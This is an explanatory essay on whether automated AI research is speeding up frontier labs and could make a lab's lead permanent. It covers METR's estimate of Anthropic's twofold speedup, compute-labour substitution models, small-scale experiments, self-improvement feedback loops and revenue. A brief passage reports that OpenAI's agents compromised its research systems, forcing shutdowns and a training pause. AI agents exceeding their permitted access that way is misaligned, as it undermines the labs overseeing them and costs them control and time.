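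Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures that other labs could also publish. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI explains that Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's ratings of its own work.

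When AI leads 26 percent of a lab's work, the speedup depends on how much staff time that saves. If those tasks had once taken 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, staff could finish the same work in 74 percent of the time, about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision would reduce that gain, while Claude's help on tasks that people still lead would increase it. Some of the 26 percent may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, so a lab without agents would probably have tolerated most of those errors.

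### What would show that progress is faster

All these figures measure how much labs use agents or how often the agents succeed, not whether models improve more in a month than they used to. OpenAI acknowledges the difference and expects overall progress to lag behind its own figures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The cleanest test would be for a lab to give similar research teams the same compute, randomly assign AI agents to half of them, and compare how much each group improves algorithmic efficiency. To measure the effect of extra chips, the lab could instead give every team the same agents and vary the compute. Both experiments would hold back some of the lab's own teams, and researchers sharing ideas across teams would make the results harder to interpret.

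The next best method is to track the models themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had staff working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, did this with the company's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the results. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (The match with Parrack's 1.9 is a coincidence. His figure compares two labs with different amounts of compute, whereas METR compares one lab with its own past.)

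METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Inference compute may still have contributed, because the agents run on it and Anthropic used far more agents in 2026 than in 2025. The lab therefore seems to have sped up by using better agents and more of them.

There are good reasons for caution about the 1.9 estimate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests cover clearly defined tasks, which are also the tasks that agents do best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of their judgement on trust.

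AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI compared several possible trend lines for four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. It thought the cause was probably reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People came up with that kind of model, and a single good idea can speed up progress, as can a large number of AI agents.

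Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, though its public wording made it sound lower. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

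The larger multiples tend to come from measures of activity. Anthropic's engineers adopted eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, which the company considered somewhat too high. The improvement in its models, which depends on every part of the work going right and not only the coding, was about twofold.

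A survey of OpenAI's researchers implies a smaller speedup. The median of 101 respondents would have given up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents. If λ is 0.51 and applies to a team's compute, that loss would slow research by about 17 percent, which means the agents make the team about 1.2 times as fast. The question was hypothetical, and researchers who are always short of chips may value them very highly. Still, people who thought agents had doubled their speed should have been willing to give up much more.

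### What more chips do not speed up

Some experiments cannot start until others have finished. If a project needs six week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it takes six weeks even if the lab has enough chips to run all six at once. Extra chips can shorten a single experiment, but only up to a point. A model learns in steps, each starting from the numbers the last step produced, and the chips have to exchange results as they go. Adding more chips to a run eventually gains almost nothing, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

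A lab with a lot of compute can run several such sequences at once, each starting from a different idea. That improves its chances of finding something good within six weeks, but it can't get the sixth result in the second week. Large training runs also delay what researchers learn, because they take months and some results come only at the end.

People also have to check the work. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. AI can do some of the checking too. Anthropic reviewed its past failures and found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on its website. A lab could decide to rely on AI reviewers anyway, and it could then use extra compute to review code as well as write it, but more mistakes would get through.

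Mistakes by agents can lose a lab more time than the agents saved. On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models it meant to release. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in total.

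Delays on that scale matter even to a lab with far more compute. With twice its rival's chips and a λ of 0.51, a lab would do in one year what takes the rival about 17 months. If it had to stop for two months of that year, it would do only about 14 months' worth of the rival's work and lose more than half of its advantage.

Choosing the right experiment may be harder to speed up than any of this. OpenAI found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's staff have far more new ideas than the company can follow up, so the hard part is picking the good ones. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor,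 GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage over AI in ideas.

Compute can make up for poor judgement when each experiment needs little of it, because a lab can try every idea. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and a good researcher can narrow the list until one in five does. A lab without that researcher needs four times as many experiments to make the same number of discoveries. The extra compute may be negligible with small models, but a single test at the largest sizes can occupy a good part of a data centre for weeks, so no lab has enough compute to try every idea at that scale.

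## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

Good judgement can also save compute, and a lab with a million AI researchers could take great care over every experiment. If this saves enough compute, a lab short of chips could make up much of the difference with good agents. Otherwise, most of the agents will be waiting for experiments to finish.

### A formula for two inputs

Economists study this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual one here assumes a constant elasticity of substitution:

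F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is research effort, the output.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour, which includes people and AI agents.
- γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.
- ρ (rho) carries the same information as σ, in a form that suits the exponents.

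At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the expression it approaches, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose a lab weights the two inputs equally, keeps its compute fixed at 1 and multiplies its labour by 1,000:

- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 2.
- If σ = 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.
- If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

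The gap between these cases widens as the lab adds more labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research output no matter how many researchers a lab adds. The limit also depends on compute's weight in the production function, γ. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise to at most 1/γ times its starting level. That is 2 times if compute's weight is one half, but 10 times if it is a tenth, as it might be in a lab with plenty of chips and too few researchers.

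Research speed rises more slowly than these figures for effort because parallel work overlaps. With a λ of 0.51, a 32-fold rise in effort makes research about six times as fast.

### What wages and chip prices suggest

A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input becomes cheaper. How far it shifts depends on σ. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab with a σ of 0.5 should raise its compute per researcher about 1.4-fold, and a lab with a σ of 2 should raise it fourfold.

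Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their data run from 2014 to 2024, though only DeepMind's cover the whole period. For each company and year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to GPU rental prices. They treated all research labour as human because AI did little research before 2025.

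They estimated σ under two assumptions and got very different results. When they treated compute as an ordinary input, σ was 2.58, which would make researchers an excellent substitute for compute. When they assumed that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models, and counted how many of those a lab could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

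The disagreement arises because a computing operation became much cheaper over the decade, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in operations, labs were shifting their spending towards an input whose price was falling, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. If it is measured in frontier experiments, labs spent a larger share on it even though its price rose faster than wages, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

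Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This weakens the frontier-experiments version most. The number of frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption holds it constant for a decade. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which by itself produces part of the very close fit.

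The more optimistic estimate is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. However, the company's researchers may also have had more compute for experiments.

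### When a shortage of compute would start to matter

With so little data from AI labs, people have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If researchers and compute are given equal weight, that figure would limit AI progress to five or six times its present pace, however many researchers a lab added.

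In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that economists measure these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. Factory data also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times.

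He also finds the implied ceilings too low. With unlimited AI researchers, a lab could improve every part of its software, design much better experiments and stop the bad ones early, none of which has a close equivalent in a factory. He considers a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement based on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

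Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop the acceleration early, but may well do so later. He says that where σ falls within his range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This slightly understates its importance, because by his formula a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if it is 0.83.

He also argues that research needs experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that quality. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms improve the largest training run by the same proportion, so a lab that needs experiments at, say, a hundredth of frontier size can run no more of them than before.

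Davidson expected this reply. He says that over ten years, training runs grew so much faster than the world's supply of AI chips that the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Labs may have kept making progress with fewer frontier-sized runs because their medium-sized runs became large enough to be informative.

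The two camps disagree more in their arguments than in their forecasts. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of progress on that scale at about 15 percent.

### Learning about large models from small ones

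Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a lab can extrapolate reliably from experiments that use a thousandth of the compute of a full-scale run, it can do a thousand of them with the compute that one full-scale run would take. Clever researchers can then make a lot of progress with a modest supply of chips.

Many useful ideas have taken little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible under a limit of either eight H100s or the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the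 same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model.

These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in a large model. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median hardware requirement would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, which a frontier lab could easily find but would be out of reach for most universities.

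The larger worry is that the most valuable ideas look unimpressive in small models. Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab measured how much several well-known techniques improved algorithmic efficiency in a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that help at every size together improved efficiency about 3.5-fold. From published work, they estimated that innovations helping mainly large models, especially the Transformer, had improved efficiency 10- to 50-fold or more and accounted for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

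The experiments support only part of this. A critic replying to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the copy on the forum LessWrong, notes that the team tested only one technique from the large-scale group, multi-query attention. That technique mainly saves memory, so a test of training compute would be expected to show little gain. The critic adds that the Transformer is already a huge improvement in very small models.

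In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most later refinements gave small gains that stayed the same as models grew, and these gains overlapped. All the tested improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM in small models, though multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

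Extending the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of that gain comes from the move to Transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Both changes become more valuable as scale increases.

A lab with a handful of chips could have seen that Transformers were better, even if it couldn't tell how much better they would become. The second change, a correction to earlier advice on how to use extra compute, would have been much harder to find with small experiments. An influential 2020 study had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, partly because it was based on small ones. This advice was about right at the sizes tested but became steadily more wasteful above them. A second study corrected it in 2022, after developers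 had already trained several large models on too little text.

The figure of 3,360 is less certain than the direction of the trend. Ho points out that the trend is extended to about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest experiments used. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, since few people have worked out how best to scale them. Better training settings could narrow the gap.

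These settings, called hyperparameters, include how much a model's numbers are adjusted after each batch of data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that careless tuning is the main reason small experiments have a bad reputation, because small models are much more sensitive to tuning. The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict how well larger ones would do. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable pattern. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could accurately predict results for a model of 268 million parameters.

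They then tried their method on where to put the layers that keep a Transformer's numbers in a stable range, a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer with about as much compute as a handful of runs at a billion parameters. A single run of that size uses the same compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters. Setting up and interpreting hundreds of tiny runs also takes patient work that AI agents could do cheaply, so this is a good example of labour replacing compute.

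The result is encouraging, with two large qualifications. The team already knew the accepted answer, and one reasonable way of fitting the curves predicted that the losing design would win at sizes they never tested. Small errors grow as predictions extend further beyond the tested sizes, so Lourie and colleagues recommend judgement and several different checks instead of simply extending a line. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

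The method also assumes that the training data stay the same, yet one of the main uses of small models is to find a good mixture of data, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes. Predictions from small models can fail when they concern the data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times a model should repeat a limited supply of data. The best number at 50 million parameters was 16, and the trend from two smaller sizes predicted 24 at 80 million, but the best number at that size was 8. If a prediction can fail over such a small increase in model size, a lab has good reason to test its data on large models too.

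This is a serious gap, because better data may account for much of the progress in AI. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design with improvements in training text from 2019 to 2025. Taken at face value, their result is that most of the gains came from data, though they call that reading naive. Ho also attributes a large share to data, partly because capabilities rose quickly over a year in which training compute grew little. If data does matter this much, the techniques that small experiments test best may not be the ones that matter most.

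However, good data could also make up for scarce compute. A lab's agents could write and check practice problems for its next model without many large training runs. Ho thinks this might even be enough for runaway progress, though some improvements in data may depend on scale.

Scale-dependence suggests that algorithms would have improved much more slowly in the past if training compute had been frozen, but its implications for the future are less certain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that large models may allow ideas that nobody could have used before. For example, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, seems to work badly below a certain model size. A lab that stopped adding compute at today's level might still have many such ideas left to find.

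### Work that only people can do

Agents may also be unable to do some research, however many chips a lab has. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models this by dividing research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Compute here means only the inference compute that runs the agents.

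The tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a lab has unlimited agents that can do 90 percent of tasks. If every task is indispensable, the maximum speedup is ten times, by Amdahl's law. Tadepalli instead assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. On that assumption, the maximum is about 366 times, or about 6 times if AI can do only half the tasks.

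Making AI agents capable of more tasks can add only so much research labor, because a lab has to divide its chips among all the tasks the agents do. If its chips can run enough agents to match the work of its 1,000 researchers, the lab has at most the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, even if AI can do almost every task. To get beyond that, it needs more chips or agents that use less compute for the same work.

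In Tadepalli's model, the acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the agents' efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. He estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, after removing the improvement that came from more compute. He estimates efficiency mainly from the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test.

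By his central estimates, each doubling of effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold but makes agents only about 2.1 times as efficient. The amount of work a lab gets from its chips is therefore probably a tighter bottleneck than people, the more obvious one. It was the tighter bottleneck in 80 percent of his simulations, and both conditions held in 49 percent.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ about tenfold, and that rate alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in his result. He also assumes that the labs have all the compute they need for experiments and training. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress, as in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, research could stall even if both of his conditions are met.

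### What this means for the ranking of labs

Take two labs where AI does all the research. One has twice as many chips. The other has better agents, which do four times as much work per chip. Let the smaller lab have 1 unit of compute for experiments and 4,000 units of labour, and the larger lab 2 units of compute and 2,000 of labour. With equal weights, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Lab with twice the chips | Lab with better agents |
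|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 532 | 1,032 |

If compute is hard to replace, the lab with more chips does twice as much research, and its rival's better agents add almost nothing. The rival does more research if compute is easy to replace. The example assumes that the rival's agents choose experiments no better than the other lab's. If they also needed half as many experiments to learn the same thing, the rival would catch up even at an elasticity of 0.5.

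More chips help in every case. If two labs had equally good software, the one with twice the chips would have twice the research effort, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity affects how much a lab with fewer chips can make up with better software.

The belief that compute will decide the race assumes both that research will accelerate enough to make a small lead permanent and that chips will determine who benefits. In this formula, the first is more likely if labour can replace compute, and the second is more likely if it can't. With a low elasticity of substitution, the lab with the most compute has a firm advantage, but research can accelerate only so far. With a high one, research can keep accelerating, but the first lab to achieve this may be the one with the best agents.

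Ideas that save more compute at larger scales add to the larger lab's advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that if a new technique helps two labs equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. But if the technique saves the smaller lab a factor of 10 and the larger one a factor of 30, the effective gap becomes thirtyfold, even if both read about it in the same paper. This matters most for small developers. If one frontier lab had twice the compute of another, the same idea would help both almost equally.

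An elasticity near 1, the upper end of Davidson's range, favours the belief most, because it has no ceiling and chips still matter a lot. Even then, in the example of the two labs above, agents that do four times the work offset a rival's twofold lead in chips.

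## Whether self-improvement would make a lead permanent

A lab that pulls ahead in automated research has better agents for finding the next improvement, but its rivals get agents of the same quality some months later. Whether the lead lasts depends on how much each improvement speeds up the search for more, and on whether the rivals have the chips and money to follow.

### How strong the feedback has to be

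Better algorithms produce a better model from the same training compute, and the better model helps find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each step of this loop with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent, and multiply the elasticities together. If a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes a lab's models 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability makes new efficiency gains arrive 0.3 percent faster, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6.

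Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, by providing tools or by using up the easy ideas. If that effect is 0.2, the total is 0.8. (In industries from farming to semiconductors the direct effect is well below 1, which is why they need ever more research to keep up a steady pace.) If a lab's labour and compute stay fixed, the total determines what happens next:

- **Below 1:** percentage growth slows down. A lab that is 1 percent more efficient makes new gains less than 1 percent faster, which isn't enough to keep up the same rate on a larger base.
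- **Exactly 1:** efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.
- **Above 1:** the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

A lab can be above 1 for a while and then drop back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose half of its training compute goes to work that agents can make more efficient, and half to work they can't improve. Even if the agents cut the first half to nothing, the run still needs the other half, so the gain is at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts are likely because agents probably help most where answers are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new network designs.

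### What the data suggest so far

To see how close labs are to the threshold, the team used the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point on the index is a small step, equal to the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Epoch AI scored the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the October version at about 134.

If a lab gains one extra point on the index, its research effort rises by some unknown percentage. Each 1 percent of extra effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency by about 1 percent, because both have roughly tripled each year. Each 1 percent of efficiency then adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the first point to lead to another, it must therefore raise research effort by about 15 percent (15.4 × 0.065 = 1).

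The actual figure seems to be lower. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025 alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. By this estimate, each point gained leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so AI is speeding up its own development, but that development could not keep accelerating on a fixed supply of people and chips.

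The fourfold figure comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Kwa (2026) estimated from the amount of code Anthropic adopts that coding agents alone had made its researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A twofold gain would give about 4 percent a point. The survey also covers human labour, which is only one part of research effort. If labour and compute matter equally, quadrupling labour doubles research effort, which again gives about 4 percent.

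But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the team believes the figure has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the latest figure would be about 19 percent a point, already above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, partly because the team assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Published estimates for frontier models range from 2.5-fold for the main stage of training, which would put the threshold at about 18 percent, to tenfold for the whole process, which would put it at about 7 percent. Research effort may also be growing much faster than the team assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the extra effort produces only the usual progress, the return on effort is lower and the threshold is higher. The calibration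 is therefore decent evidence that the loop was below 1 on average up to the middle of 2026, but poor evidence of how far below 1 it is now.

METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't settle whether self-improvement would make a lead permanent. A self-improvement loop with a strength of 0.5 would double the pace of progress without accelerating it further, because each point of progress would produce another half point, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two points.

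METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on that study, thinks the pace could keep rising. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that because training compute is not growing any faster, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If experiments and labour matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. The rate at which ideas get harder to find has also risen, so she guesses that the gain in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

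If the fourfold and twelvefold reports are comparable, which is doubtful, the rise between them would put the loop above the 15 percent threshold unless the models gained more than about eight points over the same period. Cotra says a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The next year of measurements should help to distinguish a loop of 0.5 from her extrapolation, because a loop of 0.5 would produce a steady doubling, while her extrapolation implies that the pace will soon be well beyond that.

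### When revenue buys the compute

The analysis so far has held compute fixed, but better models earn more money, which buys more chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues add this revenue loop to the research loop, and in their formula the strengths of the two are summed. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loop 0.5, neither would be enough alone, but their sum would exceed the threshold of 1. Progress could then keep accelerating for as long as the lab could keep buying chips.

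The team left revenue out of its calibration for simplicity and because the revenue loop is slower. Including it would require five more elasticities, and there is little or no direct evidence for most of them. But Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026.

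But Cunningham and colleagues point out that money raised on investors' expectations covers more of the labs' spending than current revenue does. This weakens the leader's advantage, since a lab with few customers can still buy chips if investors believe in it. It also means a leader with strong sales could run short of money if investors lost confidence in the whole industry.

### What happens to a three-month lead

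Suppose two labs have the same compute, staff and methods, and one started three months earlier. The follower goes through the same stages as the leader, three months later. If progress is accelerating, the gap in capability grows even though the gap in time does not. In this example, the leader gains 4 points in the first three months and twice as many in each later quarter:

| Month | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Gap in points | Gap in months |
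|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| 12 | 60 | 28 | 32 | 3 |

At month 12 the leader is far more capable than the follower, but the follower will reach the leader's month-12 level at month 15. If each gain from self-improvement leads to a smaller further gain, and inputs stay fixed, the leader's progress slows and the capability gap shrinks, even though the follower remains three months behind.

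The gap in time can shrink if both labs add chips at the same rate, because the follower reaches each stage with more compute than the leader had at that stage. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If both labs' compute grew that fast, and research speed rose roughly with the square root of compute (a λ of 0.51), a three-month gap would fall to about 1.6 months after a year.

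Acceleration alone, then, gives the leader a period in which its models are much better than anyone else's, but it does not increase how far ahead the leader is in time. That period matters if the leader can use it to stop the others from following, or if the outcome depends on which lab reaches some threshold first.

Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast can illustrate how more compute could help a follower overtake the leader. If the leader will reach the finish line in D months and the follower is three months behind, the follower's remaining work would take the leader D + 3 months. At 1.9 times the leader's speed, the follower needs (D + 3) ÷ 1.9 months. It finishes first if that is less than D, which means that D must be more than 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3 months.

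This result depends on several assumptions:

- The rival is 1.9 times as fast at every stage, and neither lab's share of the compute changes.
- The agents at both labs are equally good when they reach the same stage.
- The labs neither copy each other nor share discoveries.
- Neither has to stop for a failed training run, a safety problem or a government order.
- Both are heading for the same finish line, and it matters who crosses it first.

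With the same method, other advantages in compute give these results:

| Rival's compute | Rival's speed | Overtakes a 3-month lead if the finish is more than | Overtakes a 6-month lead if the finish is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 7.5 months away | 15 months away |
| 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 3.3 months away | 6.7 months away |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.4 months away | 2.7 months away |

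The formula still works if progress is accelerating, because D is the time the leader will actually take to finish. But acceleration shortens D. If the leader is 12 months from the finish line, the rival with 3.5 times the compute gets there in about 7.9 months and wins easily. If acceleration cuts the leader's time to three months, the rival needs about 3.2 months and narrowly loses.

Compute may not give a lab a permanent lead. If chips largely determine the speed of research, a lab that is ahead now but has fewer chips than its rivals will lose its lead unless the race ends soon. If the race has no end, the order can change again whenever someone else gets more compute.

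### Decisive economic advantage

RAND's report describes how an early lead could become permanent without the leader reaching any single decisive milestone. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which better technology, wider use and growing capital reinforce one another, so the gap between the leader and the follower keeps widening. Eventually the follower can no longer catch up by changing its policies or competing harder.

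The model in the report tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use, hardware, and, in some versions, other capital. Better AI leads to wider use, people learn how to improve it by using it, and the profits pay for more hardware. RAND ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, imitation and the slow build-up of capital made the two economies converge. In others, a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance.

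RAND concludes that AI that rapidly improves itself is enough to create a lasting lead, but that learning from customers or reinvesting profits in infrastructure can also create one. A follower can delay or prevent dominance that comes from these slower processes, especially if it acts while the gap is still small, but intervention rarely works once self-improvement is driving the gap.

These results show that lock-in is possible but not that it is likely, because nobody has good measurements of the quantities that determine whether it happens. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably and keep control of it. Mistakes and safety problems would slow a leader down in practice.

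Labs also differ from economies in that a lab's customers can switch to a competitor within days, whereas a country's companies and workers mostly stay when the country falls behind. A lab that falls behind may therefore not simply retrace the leader's path, because customers may not pay much for a model that was the best three months ago. Suppose the leader wins 60 percent of sales and its rival 40, and both spend the same share of revenue on compute. The leader then has 1.5 times the compute and, again with a λ of 0.51, does research about 1.2 times as fast. Its three-month lead grows to nearly six months within a year, measured at the rival's pace.

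But customers can switch to a lab with less compute just as quickly. Anthropic took much of the American business market from OpenAI despite having less compute, so OpenAI's revenue and chips did not secure its position in that case. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue grows three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, a lab with a fifth of its rival's revenue would catch up in about a year and a half.

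A group of labs may stay ahead more easily than any one of them could. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) didn't expect self-improvement to cause a sudden takeoff, but he saw two or perhaps three labs forming an oligopoly with both the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Newcomers might then find it nearly impossible to join, even while the labs in it kept overtaking one another.

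### The case that the loop is too weak

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam makes one of the most detailed cases against an intelligence explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

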